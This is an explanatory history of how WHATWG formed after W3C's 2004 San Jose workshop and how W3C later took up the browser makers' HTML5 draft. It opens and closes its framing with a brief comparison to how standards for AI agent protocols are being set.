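# How browser makers took over the HTML standard from W3C, and what it implies for AI agent standards

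## How web standards are made and why browser makers matter

HTML (HyperText Markup Language) is the language people use to write web pages. In 2004 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which then published the HTML standard, rejected a proposal to extend the language because, as W3C (2009) later explained, it conflicted with the direction already chosen for the web. People from three browser makers, Apple, Mozilla and Opera, then founded the Web Hypertext Application Technology Working Group (WHATWG) to do the work themselves. In 2019 W3C agreed to stop publishing its own version of HTML, and it now directs readers to WHATWG's version as the current standard. People are discussing the episode again because of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user by operating other software. AI developers are writing the formats these agents use to exchange messages with tools and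 with one another.

*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026), a proposal for redesigning the web around AI agents, uses HTML as an example in its discussion of governance. It argues that W3C's process produced robust standards, but slowly, and that rival browser makers could still fragment them. Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026), in *From TCP/IP to MCP*, instead compare agents' formats with the internet's older protocols. They argue that whoever defines a widely used specification has considerable power over everyone who builds on it, even if nobody formally granted that power.

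### HTML, the DOM, XML and XHTML

An HTML document is plain text with tags that mark what each piece of the text is. Take this line:

`<p>Trains run <em>daily</em>.</p>`

The `p` tags mark a paragraph and the `em` tags mark a word for emphasis. A pair of tags and its contents form an element, and elements can contain other elements. Most pages also use two other languages, CSS and JavaScript. As Vepsäläinen (2026) describes in *The Case for HTML First Web Development*, HTML usually gives the page its structure, CSS its look and JavaScript its behaviour.

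A browser turns the text into a tree of objects in its memory, the Document Object Model or DOM. For the line above the tree looks roughly like this:

`p [ "Trains run ", em [ "daily" ], "." ]`

Scripts work on the tree, so a script that replaces "daily" with "hourly" changes what the reader sees but not the file on the server. If two browsers build different trees from the same page, the same script can work in one and fail in the other, so the DOM needs a standard as much as HTML does.

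XML (Extensible Markup Language) is a general notation for labelled text, in which anyone can invent tags:

`<train><from>Leeds</from><departs>09:15</departs></train>`

XML and HTML both descend from SGML (Standard Generalized Markup Language), an older and more elaborate system. W3C's *Extensible Markup Language Version 1.0 Part I* (1997), an early draft, described XML as "an extremely simple dialect of SGML" that would let people send all kinds of marked-up documents over the web as easily as they sent HTML. This simplicity comes with strict rules. An author must close every element in the right order, and a program that finds a mistake must stop normal processing.

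XHTML is HTML's vocabulary under XML's rules. In HTML an author writes a line break as `<br>`; in XHTML the same element needs a closing slash:

`<p>Platform 2<br />Change at York</p>`

The first version of XHTML came out in 2000. According to The History of the Web, a single syntax error could keep an XHTML page from loading properly. The syntax was strict because W3C members hoped that one document could serve browsers, televisions and even refrigerators. W3C then began work on a successor, XHTML 2, which was a much bigger break. A List Apart explains that W3C designed it without backwards compatibility, which keeps existing pages working when a specification changes.

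HTML can still be written in XML. W3C's *HTML* (2011) treated HTML as an abstract language that could be written in any number of notations, and described two of them, the HTML syntax and the XML syntax. The standard that WHATWG (2025) maintains covers both.

### What a browser engine does

The engine is the part of a browser that reads web pages and displays them. Firefox uses Gecko, Safari uses WebKit, and Chrome and Microsoft's Edge use Blink. An engine works out the character encoding of the bytes it receives from the network, splits the characters into tags and text, and builds a tree called the DOM from them. It then applies the CSS, calculates where everything goes and draws the result. Scripts run along the way and may change the tree, which makes the engine repeat some of these steps.

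Much of the difficulty comes from bad markup. For example, an author might write `<em><p></em></p>`, closing the two elements in the wrong order. An XML program stops at this error, but an HTML engine continues, and for years each browser maker chose its own way to interpret such markup. According to Leanpub's *Chapter 1. Introduction*, from a book on HTML parsing, Internet Explorer 6 turned such input into a structure that was not a tree, and scripts trying to walk through it could loop forever.

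Browser engines determine what HTML means in practice, even where the specification differs. HTML 2 to HTML 4 formally followed SGML's rules for reading a document, but few browsers, if any, ever read HTML that way (WHATWG, 2024). A page could therefore follow the formal rules and still display incorrectly.

Leanpub's *Chapter 2. The HTML parser* describes a smaller case in which the standard changed to match what software makers and page authors were doing. The tag `<meta http-equiv>` was originally an instruction for web servers, which were supposed to scan each file for it and set the matching HTTP headers. Servers never did this, but browsers read the tag, and page authors came to use it to declare a page's character encoding. Some left out the quotation marks, which turned `charset=utf-8` into a separate attribute, and the HTML standard eventually accepted a shorter tag based on that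 form, `<meta charset="utf-8">`.

### W3C in the early 2000s

A web standard is a document that describes a technology precisely enough for several parties to build it separately and have their versions work together. Responsibility for the HTML standard has moved between organizations more than once. MIT's *Lecture 23 Web Standards* attributes HTML 2 to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the group of engineers that develops most internet protocols, and HTML 3.2 and 4 to W3C.

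W3C was founded in October 1994. It had 365 member organisations on 28 April 2004, according to *Registered as a W3C Member* (2004), an announcement by Mitsue-Links, a company that had joined that month. W3C was not a legal entity of its own. Three research institutions, MIT in the United States, ERCIM in France and Keio University in Japan, ran it jointly and signed its contracts.

From July 2002, W3C charged companies with revenue of 50 million dollars or more 57,500 US dollars a year for membership, and everyone else a tenth of that, according to its *fee history*. In *World Wide Web Consortium Lowers Membership Fee for Organizations in Developing Countries* (2005), W3C acknowledged that cost was one of the greatest obstacles to joining a large consortium. It cut fees for small companies and non-profits in developing countries to between 15 and 60 per cent of their former level. W3C had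 no membership class meant for individuals, but the chair of a group could bring in an outsider as an Invited Expert.

W3C's *World Wide Web Consortium Process Document* (2004) sets out who decided what. Each member had one seat on the Advisory Committee, which reviewed finished specifications and proposals for new work. A paid staff, the Team, ran the organisation. The Director, Tim Berners-Lee, who had invented the web, led it as technical architect. He appointed group chairs, judged whether consensus existed and decided whether a specification could advance.

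Working Groups, typically of fewer than fifteen people, wrote the specifications. Their participants were employees of member organisations, W3C staff and Invited Experts. Consensus meant that a substantial number of participants supported a decision and nobody objected. If someone objected, the chair could still record the decision and move on. The dissenter could then register a formal objection, and if it included technical arguments and a proposed remedy, the chair had to report it to the Director when the specification next came up for advancement. Groups voted only as a last resort, and each organisation had one vote however many people it had sent.

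In a provision directly relevant to what happened in 2004, W3C let Advisory Committee members appeal a decision to start a new line of work, but not a decision against starting one. W3C reasoned that writing a new proposal would generally be simpler than appealing. Members who wanted work that W3C had declined could therefore submit a new proposal or do the work elsewhere.

A specification that did get started went through these steps:

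| Step | What had to happen | Formal review |
|---|---|---|
| Working Draft | The group agreed to publish, with or without consensus on the content, and normally issued a new draft every three months | Comments at any time |
| Last Call | The group declared its requirements met, or reported which were not, and asked for remaining comments | Normally at least three weeks |
| Candidate Recommendation | The Director called on developers to implement the text | A minimum period set case by case |
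| Proposed Recommendation | The group showed that every feature had an implementation, preferably two that worked together | At least four weeks, by the Advisory Committee |
| Recommendation | The Director found significant support and published the text | None |

Specifications took years, although the minimum lengths set for two of the review periods add up to only seven weeks. The working group had to answer every substantive comment. A substantive change after Last Call sent the document back to Working Draft, unless the group was only dropping a feature it had already marked as at risk. Adding a feature to a finished Recommendation meant repeating the whole sequence. W3C has since abolished the Proposed Recommendation stage. PPC Land's *W3C streamlines web standards process with major document updates* attributes this to complaints from working groups that the stage took time and added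 little useful review.

The implementation requirement gave software makers influence that did not depend on votes. For HTML, an implementation usually meant a browser, and only a handful of organisations made one. Their influence fell short of a veto because the Director could waive the requirement, and the rules did not say that the implementation had to be a widely used browser. So W3C could in principle publish an HTML Recommendation that no major browser followed.

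### Voluntary standards, formal and de facto

The word "Recommendation" is meant literally, as W3C recommended that people deploy its specifications widely but could not make them do so. Member companies had to follow W3C's procedures and patent policy, but they could still choose whether to build what a Recommendation described.

By 2004 most browsers had begun to support XHTML, as The History of the Web recounts, but Internet Explorer, by far the most widely used, had not, and W3C could do nothing about that. Authors who wanted XHTML wrote it in a style that older browsers could read as ordinary HTML. The space in `<br />` comes from this style, because Netscape 4 read `<br/>` as an unknown element named "br/". These pages used XHTML's syntax, but browsers that read them as HTML still tolerated their errors.

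A formal standard is one that a recognised body has approved by its own procedure, while a de facto standard holds because everybody uses it. HTML 4's SGML rules were formally approved but little used. The encoding tag was in common use before it was approved. A specification is most useful to an author when it is both formally approved and widely used.

The term "formal standards body" is not used consistently. Bucknall and colleagues follow a classification that reserves "formal" for organisations such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), counts the IETF among industry-led consortia without government recognition, and puts standards promoted by a single company in a separate category. W3C did not call itself a formal standards body either. A 2004 slide from its Italian office said that W3C "is not a standard organization" and described its Recommendations as de facto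 standards that did not result from market dominance. For the history of HTML, it is more useful to distinguish formal standards bodies, meaning organisations such as W3C that have members and a fixed approval procedure, from the implementers who build the software.

Bucknall and colleagues attribute the success of protocols to network effects, meaning that a protocol benefits each new adopter more the more adopters it already has. HTML works the same way. Once millions of pages have been written for one way of reading HTML, the maker of a new browser has every reason to read it that way too, and little reason to follow the formal standard where it differs. Contributors to W3C community notes on WebMCP, a proposed way for web pages to offer functions to AI agents, raise the same concern when they ask whether Chrome's implementation will become the de facto standard "regardless of community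 input".

### Who has a stake in HTML

Browser makers spend engineering time on every feature, and they get blamed when a page breaks. Site authors want features that work reliably in every browser, and they want their ten-year-old pages to keep working. Toolmakers produce validators that check HTML, as well as the editors and content management systems that let many authors write it without seeing it. They can invest in a standard that browsers then neglect, as happened with XHTML, which most editors and content management systems supported by 2004. Most users never think about HTML, but its design affects their privacy, their security, and whether a page works in their language.

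People who rely on assistive technology depend on details that other users may never notice. A screen reader, which speaks a page aloud, can do little with a picture unless the author has described it:

`<img src="plan.png" alt="Station plan: lifts beside platform 4">`

The browser has to pass that description to the screen reader, so the author, the browser maker and the maker of the screen reader must all agree on what `alt` means. WHATWG's edition of the standard for web developers has separate rules for describing charts, logos, purely decorative images and pictures in private email. When W3C announced the 2019 agreement, it named accessibility, internationalisation and privacy among the areas in which HTML had to keep improving.

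These groups have never been equally represented where the standards are written. *Who shapes Web standards?* (Xavier, Rocha and Cortiz, 2025) counted the people whom organisations had placed in W3C's groups in July 2024. Google had by far the most, with 693, and the top four organisations were all major browser makers. In the groups open only to members, staff and invited experts, 20 of 397 organisations supplied half the representatives. Participation was much less concentrated in the groups open to anyone, and Xavier and colleagues suspect that the membership fee is part of the reason. The figures describe W3C two decades after the events of 2004, and headcount is only a rough measure of influence when each organisation has one vote. They do show that members with equal voting rights still bring very different resources.

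Browser makers would have an advantage even if every group sent the same number of people, because they can decline to build a feature they dislike, while authors, toolmakers and disability organisations have to persuade somebody else. Authors do have one strong, mostly unintended influence over browser makers through the pages they have already published. If a browser stops displaying those pages properly, its users have a reason to switch to one that still does.

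## 2004: the vote in San Jose and the founding of WHATWG

W3C published HTML 4.01 in December 1999 and then stopped developing the language, apart from rewriting it in XML as XHTML. Yet *Shaping the Future of HTML* (1998), W3C's page for a workshop in May 1998, had denied that W3C had given up on HTML and said the organisers expected it to remain vital for years. T. V. Raman of IBM remembered the outcome differently. According to minutes quoted in *Why not HTML?* (2007), he told another workshop in June 2004 that 100 people had agreed six years earlier that HTML was dead, and that it was appalling to reopen the question.

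By then, W3C's groups were writing XML languages for authors to combine with XHTML. SVG (Scalable Vector Graphics) describes drawings, and SMIL (Synchronized Multimedia Integration Language) describes the timing of sound, video and animation. XForms describes forms, and it separates a form's data and rules from the controls on the screen so that the same form can appear on a phone or be read aloud by a program.

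Meanwhile, developers were using web pages as programs. W3C (2004) gave auctions, maps, calendars and chat as examples when it invited people to the workshop. Developers built these from HTML forms and JavaScript, and had to write a script even to check that a user had filled in a field.

Microsoft was preparing an alternative for Longhorn, the next version of Windows, expected in 2006. Avalon was its new system for drawing graphics, text and controls, and XAML was a markup language for describing a program's interface. Brendan Eich of Mozilla, who had created JavaScript, wrote in *The non-world non-wide non-web* that programs built this way would have a huge advantage because they would arrive over the network, as web pages do, and run in a sandbox, which limits what a program can do to the computer.

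### What Opera and Mozilla proposed

In a joint position paper for the workshop, Opera and Mozilla warned of "a rising threat of single-vendor solutions" and called for browsers to ship first versions of a shared alternative before the end of 2004. Ian Hickson of Opera, who co-wrote the paper, told InternetNews (*Mozilla, Opera Join Forces For New W3C Proposal*, 2004) that otherwise Microsoft's Avalon and .NET framework would be the de facto standard for web applications in ten years.

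The paper set out seven principles, which O'Reilly, a publisher of computing books, reproduces in an excerpt from *HTML5: Up and Running*. In short:

1. Build on HTML, CSS, the DOM and JavaScript, which authors already know, and make the basic features usable in Internet Explorer 6 without binary plug-ins.
2. Define error handling in enough detail that browser makers need not invent their own or reverse engineer a competitor's.
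3. Recover gracefully from authors' mistakes, as CSS does, instead of failing visibly, as XML does.
4. Justify every feature by a practical use case, preferably a real site whose authors had settled for a poor workaround.
5. Accept that scripting is here to stay, but use declarative markup where that is more convenient.
6. Avoid separate versions of a technology for particular devices.
7. Keep mailing lists, archives and drafts open to the public.

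"Declarative" markup states what the author wants and leaves the browser to carry it out, while "imperative" code gives the steps.

The condition about Internet Explorer 6 was the most restrictive. A binary plug-in is compiled software that a user has to install, such as Adobe's viewer for SVG. Opera and Mozilla wanted to rely on what Internet Explorer already contained: scripts, style sheets and "behaviors", which are script files that a page attaches to its elements through a style sheet. Suppose a new attribute marks a field as compulsory:

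`<input name="email" required>`

A browser that supports the attribute does not send the form while the field is empty. Internet Explorer 6 ignores the attribute, but a script on the page can look for it and make the same check. The page's author writes the markup once, and the user installs nothing. XForms had no such fallback, because a browser that didn't support it displayed the form's text, but nothing worked.

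Hickson was already editing a specification along these lines, Web Forms 2.0, which extended the forms chapter of HTML 4.01. BitWorking's *3270 Redux* (2004) described Web Forms 2.0 as a direct reaction to XForms' complexity and incompatibility with existing pages, and noted that no standards organisation backed it.

### The workshop of 1 and 2 June

The workshop took place at Adobe's offices in San Jose, California. Anyone who submitted a position paper could attend, W3C member or not, but each organisation could send at most three people. About 60 people came. *The W3C Workshop on Web Applications and Compound Documents* (Jackson, 2004) lists 43 papers, with the joint paper appearing twice. Microsoft, Mozilla and Opera were the only makers of mass-market desktop browsers on the list. Many of the other papers came from phone companies, such as Nokia, Vodafone and Motorola, and from firms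 with SVG or XForms products.

Håkon Wium Lie of Opera opened the joint presentation with a version of the game *Lemmings* written in HTML and JavaScript. He admitted the code was "scary inside", but it showed what people could already do. Hickson argued for backwards compatibility, saying that web authors used only the parts of CSS and other formats that Internet Explorer supported. According to his account, quoted in Isolani's *Tim Berners Lee and reinventing HTML* (2006), the only sustained spontaneous applause came when somebody replied that it was time to drop HTML and Internet Explorer 6 from the plans.

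The people who wanted to move beyond HTML had substantial reasons, recorded in the draft minutes of the first day (W3C, 2004). Matt May, who worked on accessibility at W3C, had earlier built online grocery shops and admitted he had helped break the web by doing so. Developers like him had used HTML for appearance and scripted everything else, in so many different ways that screen readers could not interpret the result. Most of those scripts did a few common jobs, such as validation, that XForms could already express as markup. John Boyer, whose company PureEdge sold XForms software, said a customer's developers had wanted a month just to work out how to build an application with HTML, JavaScript and Java, while his colleague delivered it the same day in declarative markup.

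Chris Lilley of W3C argued against the Internet Explorer condition. He said that half the users of version 6 had upgraded to it, so people did change browsers, and that a standard designed around version 6 would look shortsighted once Longhorn came out. Raman said, "Don't let the browser do the leading, let the W3C." He thought the web had stagnated because W3C had paid too much attention to browsers.

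Phones gave this side a plausible way to reach users without Microsoft. Stark (2004) explained in *Sony Ericsson position paper* that the company's phones already supported XHTML, SMIL and SVG, but in three separate applications, and that customers wanted pages combining them. According to the W3C (2004) chat log, on the second day Lilley contrasted an experimental W3C browser, which had 50 users worldwide, with 500 million phones, which their owners replaced quickly.

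On the desktop the same people had no comparable plan. When a participant from IBM asked how to get XHTML into Internet Explorer, Microsoft's representatives promised nothing. Hickson also noticed that people who considered the browser dead still complained that Mozilla, Opera and Safari were crippling the adoption of XForms and SVG by not supporting them. If XForms needed those three browsers to succeed, it certainly needed Internet Explorer, which most people used.

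### The straw polls

At the end of the second day the organisers put several questions to the room. Dean Jackson of W3C proposed the questions about mobile formats and use cases, and Hickson proposed the one about HTML. W3C gave these results in its official summary:

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Should W3C write a specification combining subsets of its formats, mainly for mobile devices, with a test suite? | 19 | 0 |
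| Should the work on mobile formats start as soon as possible? | 21 | 0 |
| Should W3C charter a group to study use cases for web applications and draw up a roadmap? | 23 | 2 |
| Should the work on use cases start as soon as possible? | 23 | 2 |
| Should W3C develop declarative extensions to HTML and CSS, and imperative extensions to the DOM, for web applications of medium complexity? | 8 | 11 |
| Should W3C develop only the declarative extensions to HTML and CSS? | 8 | 14 |

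Histories disagree about the score because there were two versions of the HTML question. The version that included the DOM lost by 8 to 11, and the version that left it out lost by 8 to 14. Leaving out the DOM therefore won Opera and Mozilla no extra support and brought three more votes against them. O'Reilly's excerpt gives the 8 to 11 result. W3C's wiki page *2004WebAppsWorkshop/reactions* gives 8 to 14, but quotes the wording that lost by 8 to 11.

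The 19 to 0 result was less decisive than it looks. Baron (2004), an account by David Baron of Mozilla, quotes draft minutes in which the question was where the work should happen "if there is to be a profile" (a subset of a format for particular devices). Nobody asked whether there should be one. Baron opposed device-specific profiles, as the joint paper did, so he had no answer to give. He also objected that the meeting ended half an hour early, with hardly any discussion of the polls, and that more than half of the roughly 46 people in the room had not voted at all. The official figures support him on the HTML question, where 19 people voted on one wording and 22 on the other, but not on use cases, where the 25 votes were a little over half the room.

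The polls did not bind W3C. They recorded the views of people in the room, including non-members, and W3C's members never formally voted on extending HTML. But W3C's staff followed the results and announced that W3C did not intend to put any resources into extending HTML and CSS for web applications, beyond what its existing groups were already doing. On 21 July Jackson (2004) reported that members were reviewing a draft charter for the other two areas, and that the web applications group would begin with requirements and use cases. Starting from that stage, the group could hardly have produced anything for browsers to ship by the end of the year.

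### How the browser makers reacted

Baron concluded that W3C was no longer the main organisation to look to for web standards. He argued that, as a consortium, it did what its members wanted, and that most of them now cared about closed settings such as company intranets or content that a phone operator sells to its own customers. In those settings one company chooses the software at both ends, so it matters little whether rival products work together. Baron also complained that W3C had made the move to XHTML needlessly hard, though he did not object to XHTML itself. For example, W3C had published an SVG specification that conflicted with CSS and did not explain how to combine SVG with older formats.

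Eich was ruder, calling the plan for a new web built on XHTML, SVG, SMIL and XForms "just that — a dream". He pointed out that W3C had only a few hundred tests for SVG, far too few to make implementations agree. He wanted small improvements to HTML, with scripts to make them work in Internet Explorer, because web authors cared about how many people used a browser.

Hickson put more weight on who had attended. He wrote that many participants had SVG, XForms or XHTML products to sell, and that the browser makers were easily outnumbered. He considered three options: developing the specifications in public and submitting them to a standards body later, forgetting about standardisation, or joining whatever group W3C set up and implementing its results years later, knowing that few people would use them. He leaned towards the first.

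Raman did not change his mind either. In March 2005, he wrote that it was understandable but lamentable that some of the web's former revolutionaries wanted to stay with the past (Raman, 2005).

### The announcement of 4 June

Two days after the workshop, Hickson announced WHATWG. He described it as a "loose, unofficial, and open collaboration" of browser makers and interested parties in WHATWG's *WHAT open mailing list announcement* (2004). The group would write specifications for mass-market browsers, "in particular Safari, Mozilla, and Opera", and publish its drafts continuously. Anyone could join its mailing list, which carried 809 messages by the end of June, according to WHATWG's *June 2004 Archives by date* (2004).

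The founders did not present this break as permanent. Hickson wrote that the group intended to submit its results to a standards organisation, which could use them as the basis for formally extending HTML. According to the group's home page, quoted in Udell (2004), many members were active in W3C and would hand the work over once it was mature enough.

The work behind WHATWG began before the vote. The group's announcement mentions several months of earlier work by private e-mail, mostly on forms, and two days before the polls Hickson was already talking about an open standard from W3C "or another group". The polls settled where the work would continue, so if they had gone the other way, the same draft would presumably have gone to W3C. O'Reilly's excerpt oversimplifies by presenting the founding as a consequence of the vote, after which the losers could only give up or carry on outside W3C.

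Anyone could comment on a WHATWG draft, but the founders had fixed its direction in advance. Jim Ley, an independent developer who had submitted a paper to the workshop, asked on the mailing list how the members had reached the consensus they kept invoking. Hickson (2004) replied in *Suggested changes to Web Forms 2.0, 2004-07-01 working*, "Over a beer in a San Jose bar, if I'm not mistaken." In an earlier exchange, Hickson (2004) told Ley that employees of Opera and Mozilla made up more than half of the members, and that the position paper was the basis of the project and not up for discussion.

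### Internet Explorer's share and Microsoft's absence

The founders' browsers had few users between them. The participant from IBM put Internet Explorer's share at over 90 per cent, and Isolani's *WHAT about Internet Explorer?* (2004), published on 10 June, put version 6 alone at 90 per cent. Rowe (2004) quotes an exchange on the WHATWG list in which one participant argued that web authors would not build sites that failed for nine in ten visitors. These are round figures from people in the debate, but they are consistent, and they leave about a tenth of the market for all other browsers, including Opera, Safari and Mozilla's.

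So the browser makers who founded WHATWG could not impose a feature by shipping it. If Opera, Apple and Mozilla had all adopted an extension that did nothing in Internet Explorer, most authors would have ignored it, as they ignored SVG. The first of the seven principles mattered so much because the founders could still design features that authors could make work in Internet Explorer without Microsoft's cooperation.

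Microsoft did not join, and its representatives had given most of the likely reasons in San Jose. Alex Hopmann, who worked on Avalon, said that the Internet Explorer team was busy with security. Microsoft had no plans to replace the browser's engine, which it had tuned to display the web with all its existing bugs. Hopmann also expected standards for programming interfaces to fail, because they made platforms fragile and insecure, and he advised W3C to focus on declarative formats for long-lived content. Microsoft did not plan to submit XAML to W3C, since it was a markup language for Windows. Hopmann did not mention the obvious commercial reason for staying out, which was that better web applications would have run on every operating system and competed with programs written for Avalon. WHATWG also had no patent policy, and the browser makers added one only years later.

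Some people at Microsoft still wanted to maintain HTML. Tantek Çelik, its representative in W3C's XHTML group, told the workshop that Microsoft wanted corrections and test suites for HTML 4 and XHTML 1, while most of the group was working on XHTML 2. Steven Pemberton of W3C replied that if Microsoft wanted this work done, it would have to do it itself. Çelik left both the group and Microsoft less than a month later.

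In August Hickson wrote that WHATWG would hardly have to worry about backwards compatibility if Microsoft had not stalled Internet Explorer's development. He saw no evidence that the company would make any relevant improvement to the browser's standards support in the next five years.

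## 2004 to 2009: a specification based on what browsers do, and W3C's adoption of it

WHATWG's founders had promised in 2004 to define error handling precisely. This meant finding out what browsers did with broken pages, because SGML had no rules for handling errors. Ian Hickson, who worked for Google by early 2006, did much of this by experiment. He mentioned his "frustrated parser reverse-engineering" in a blog post that Karl Dubost of W3C copied to a mailing list. In 2007 Hickson listed an editor's duties, which included reverse engineering browsers, studying how authors wrote pages and testing proposals.

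### Two rules for the same mistake

A parser is the part of an engine that turns a page's text into a tree. Suppose an author closes bold and italic text in the wrong order:

`<b>1<i>2</b>3</i>`

When an XML parser reads `<b>1<i>2</b>`, it reaches `</b>` while `i` is still open inside `b`. XML only lets an author close the innermost open element, so the parser reports a fatal error and stops normal processing. According to *XHTML 2 Cancelled*, a post on a Microsoft blog, an XHTML page with such a mistake "simply renders nothing".

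The steps below show how an HTML parser handles this case, following *Parsing HTML documents*, a chapter of WHATWG's current standard. As it reads, the parser keeps one record of the elements that are still open and another of the formatting elements, such as `b` and `i`, whose end tags it has not yet read.

| Next piece | What the parser does | Open elements | Formatting list |
|---|---|---|---|
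| `<b>` | Adds a `b` element | b | b |
| `1` | Puts the text in `b` | b | b |
| `<i>` | Adds an `i` element inside `b` | b, i | b, i |
| `2` | Puts the text in `i` | b, i | b, i |
| `</b>` | Notes an error, closes both elements, and takes only `b` off the formatting list | none | i |
| `3` | Finds `i` on the list but not open, so adds a second `i` after `b` and puts the text there | i | i |
| `</i>` | Closes the second `i` and takes it off the list | none | none |

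The result is this tree:

`b [ "1", i [ "2" ] ], i [ "3" ]`

The reader sees a bold 1, a bold italic 2 and an italic 3, which is probably what the author meant. Scripts find the same three elements in every browser that applies these rules.

The case is harder when the element left open inside `b` is a paragraph, as in `<b>1<p>2</b>3</p>`. If the parser closed the paragraph at `</b>`, the 3 would fall outside it. Instead, the parser moves the paragraph out of `b` and puts a new `b` inside it:

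`b [ "1" ], p [ b [ "2" ], "3" ]`

WHATWG calls this procedure the "adoption agency algorithm" because it causes elements to change parents. WHATWG acknowledges that other algorithms could handle the same markup. Browser makers had chosen different ones, so WHATWG could not just copy what browsers did. Where they disagreed, it had to pick one behaviour that all of them could adopt without breaking many pages.

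Bad markup is still an error under these rules, and a program that checks pages must report the misplaced `</b>`. WHATWG allows a browser to abandon the page at this or any other error, as an XML parser does, but a browser that continues must follow the standard's instructions.

### Why no browser maker could be strict alone

Browser makers could not realistically give up on pages with syntax errors. In August 2006 Hickson tested 667,416 HTML files and found syntax errors in 626,575, or almost 94 per cent. Atwood, in *It's a Malformed World*, quotes Hickson's conclusion that a browser with a visible warning "would be basically always saying" that the page was broken.

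In September Hickson gave figures for a much larger collection of billions of pages. About 78 per cent of the pages had syntax errors, even without counting missing or incorrect document type declarations and stray slashes in tags, which were both very common. The median page had fifteen errors. Misplaced content in tables and wrongly nested forms were among the most frequent.

Several people disputed how representative these pages were. When Bjoern Hoehrmann objected that a huge sample can still be biased, Hickson reworded his claim as an opinion. Korpela (2007) argued that the pages were not a sample at all, since Hickson could not say what population they came from. Dubost (2008) pointed out that 90 per cent of documents does not mean 90 per cent of authors, because many people and tools contribute to a single page. These are fair objections to the exact percentages, but other researchers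 found similar results. *Prevalence and classification of web page defects* studied about 100,000 popular sites and found that over 95 per cent did not follow W3C's HTML standards. Little has changed since. *0 of the Global Top 200 Websites Use Valid HTML* (Meiert, 2025) found no error-free home page among the 200 most visited sites.

Hickson's figures also do not show how many pages an XML parser would have rejected. He counted violations of HTML's rules, some of which, such as misplaced content in a table, can occur in well-formed XML. But a plain `<br>`, which HTML allows, is a fatal error in XML, so many pages that passed his test would have failed as XML.

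A browser that applied XML's rule to every page would therefore have been unable to display most of the web, while its competitors still could. Firefox, Opera and Safari instead applied the rule only to pages whose server labelled them as XML. Internet Explorer did not support such pages, so few authors had a reason to send them. Dorward (2007) reported that most authors he had discussed it with liked the strict rules, but that the lack of support from Microsoft and from Google's crawler discouraged them.

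Tolerating malformed markup also creates security risks. Hantke and Stock, of the CISPA security research centre in Germany, link it to attacks such as mutation XSS, in which markup passes a site's filter as harmless but becomes a working script when the browser repairs it. Specified error handling at least lets filter developers know in advance how browsers will repair markup.

### "Reinventing HTML" and the replies

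On 27 October 2006 Tim Berners-Lee, W3C's Director, conceded much of what Opera and Mozilla had argued in San Jose. He wrote in *Reinventing HTML* (2006) that the attempt to move the world to XML all at once "didn't work", and that most people who produced HTML had not moved, "largely because the browsers didn't complain". He now thought it necessary to improve HTML incrementally, with browser makers "intimately involved and committed".

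Berners-Lee announced a completely new HTML group, with a new chair, which would develop HTML and its XML form in parallel. A separate group would continue XHTML 2, and the HTML work would not depend on it. For forms, he proposed a compromise language that would include all of HTML's existing forms and be compatible with XForms. He still wanted the move toward XML, "a transition to well-formed world", to continue alongside this work.

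Berners-Lee's post did not promise that W3C would work with WHATWG, although O'Reilly's excerpt presents it as announcing that. He called WHATWG a breakaway group that had attracted reviewers despite having no formal process or accountability measures. Anne van Kesteren, a WHATWG participant, welcomed the post as a victory. In a comment on van Kesteren's *Victory*, Henri Sivonen, another participant, observed that Berners-Lee's post did not read as an endorsement of HTML5. Maciej Stachowiak of Apple advised waiting to see the new group's charter and members.

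In *Why Tim Berners-Lee is Wrong*, Elliotte Rusty Harold, a supporter of XHTML, argued that the problem was W3C's neglect of HTML since 1999, not XHTML or its strict syntax. While W3C worked on large technologies such as XForms and SVG, he argued, authors still had no way to mark up a date or to log out of a site that used the web's built-in password system. This complaint was close to WHATWG's. Harold also believed that XHTML was winning, because more and more pages used it. His argument was weaker here, because browsers read most of those pages as ordinary HTML and ignored their XML errors.

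Other critics doubted that W3C could succeed with any version of HTML. *Reinventing HTML: it may be too late*, a post on the site ITWriting, called the announcement "a huge admission of failure". It said that a new HTML might have mattered in 2002, but that the interesting work had since moved to JavaScript and Adobe's Flash, and that everything depended on whether Microsoft, Adobe, Google and Mozilla would support the result. In *HTML Changeover*, Tim Bray (2006), a co-editor of the XML specification, was more hopeful, if only because W3C's recent effect on HTML had been "essentially zero".

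Web authors who had taken W3C's earlier advice felt let down. In the comments W3C collected on the post, one person complained of having just learned to love XHTML, only for someone to "reanimate HTML". Two others wanted W3C to write its own browser engine, or all browsers to share one, because a new specification would achieve nothing if browser makers ignored it.

### The new HTML Working Group

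W3C's draft *HTML WG charter* (2006) named Chris Wilson of Microsoft as the group's first chair. In *You me and the W3C aka Reinventing HTML* (2007), Wilson recalled telling W3C that he would consider the job only if the other browser makers thought he was a good choice. He saw himself as a moderate between W3C and WHATWG, whose members wanted to develop HTML outside W3C.

The group started on 7 March 2007 with Wilson and W3C's Dan Connolly as co-chairs. In its announcement, W3C (2007) acknowledged that browser makers had been slow to adopt XHTML because so much existing content was HTML, and that this slow adoption had given people writing desktop pages little reason to switch. W3C still considered XHTML valuable on phones and in company systems, and it gave XHTML 2 its own working group.

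Under its charter, the HTML group was to "actively pursue convergence with WHATWG", and Connolly (2007) invited WHATWG's mailing list to take part. Hickson welcomed the new group on WHATWG's blog, though he was surprised that W3C had not contacted WHATWG while drawing up the charter. He also gave readers step-by-step instructions for joining as Invited Experts, who did not have to pay a W3C membership fee or attend meetings, and urged them to join before the work started.

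By the end of April the group had 383 participants, who had sent over 1,700 messages that month, according to van Kesteren's *HTML5 vote* (2007). A W3C working group typically had fewer than fifteen participants.

W3C also had a patent policy that bound participants, and WHATWG did not. In a message that Stachowiak quoted, one member of the new group blamed the lack of such a policy for keeping "the dominant browser in the market" out of WHATWG. At W3C, Microsoft could work on the same text as its competitors.

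### The proposal of April 2007

On 9 April Stachowiak (2007) sent the group a proposal from Apple, Mozilla and Opera. It had three parts:

- The group would adopt WHATWG's HTML5, made up of two drafts called Web Applications 1.0 and Web Forms 2.0, as its starting point.
- W3C would name its next version of the language "HTML 5".
- Hickson would be the editor, for continuity with WHATWG.

In return, the three companies would arrange a non-exclusive copyright assignment to W3C, which would let W3C publish the text while they kept their rights to it. The group could still revise anything in the text. David Baron and Brendan Eich signed for Mozilla, Lars Erik Bolstad and Håkon Wium Lie for Opera, and Dave Hyatt and Stachowiak for Apple.

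Doug Schepers, a member of the group, asked whether this was an ultimatum, and Stachowiak said it was not. Hickson replied that WHATWG would go on developing its specification whatever W3C decided, and would keep it compatible with W3C's unless the W3C group went "off in the weeds" and browser makers ignored it. W3C was still in a weak position. If it refused the text, it would have to write a rival to a specification that three of the four leading browser makers already preferred.

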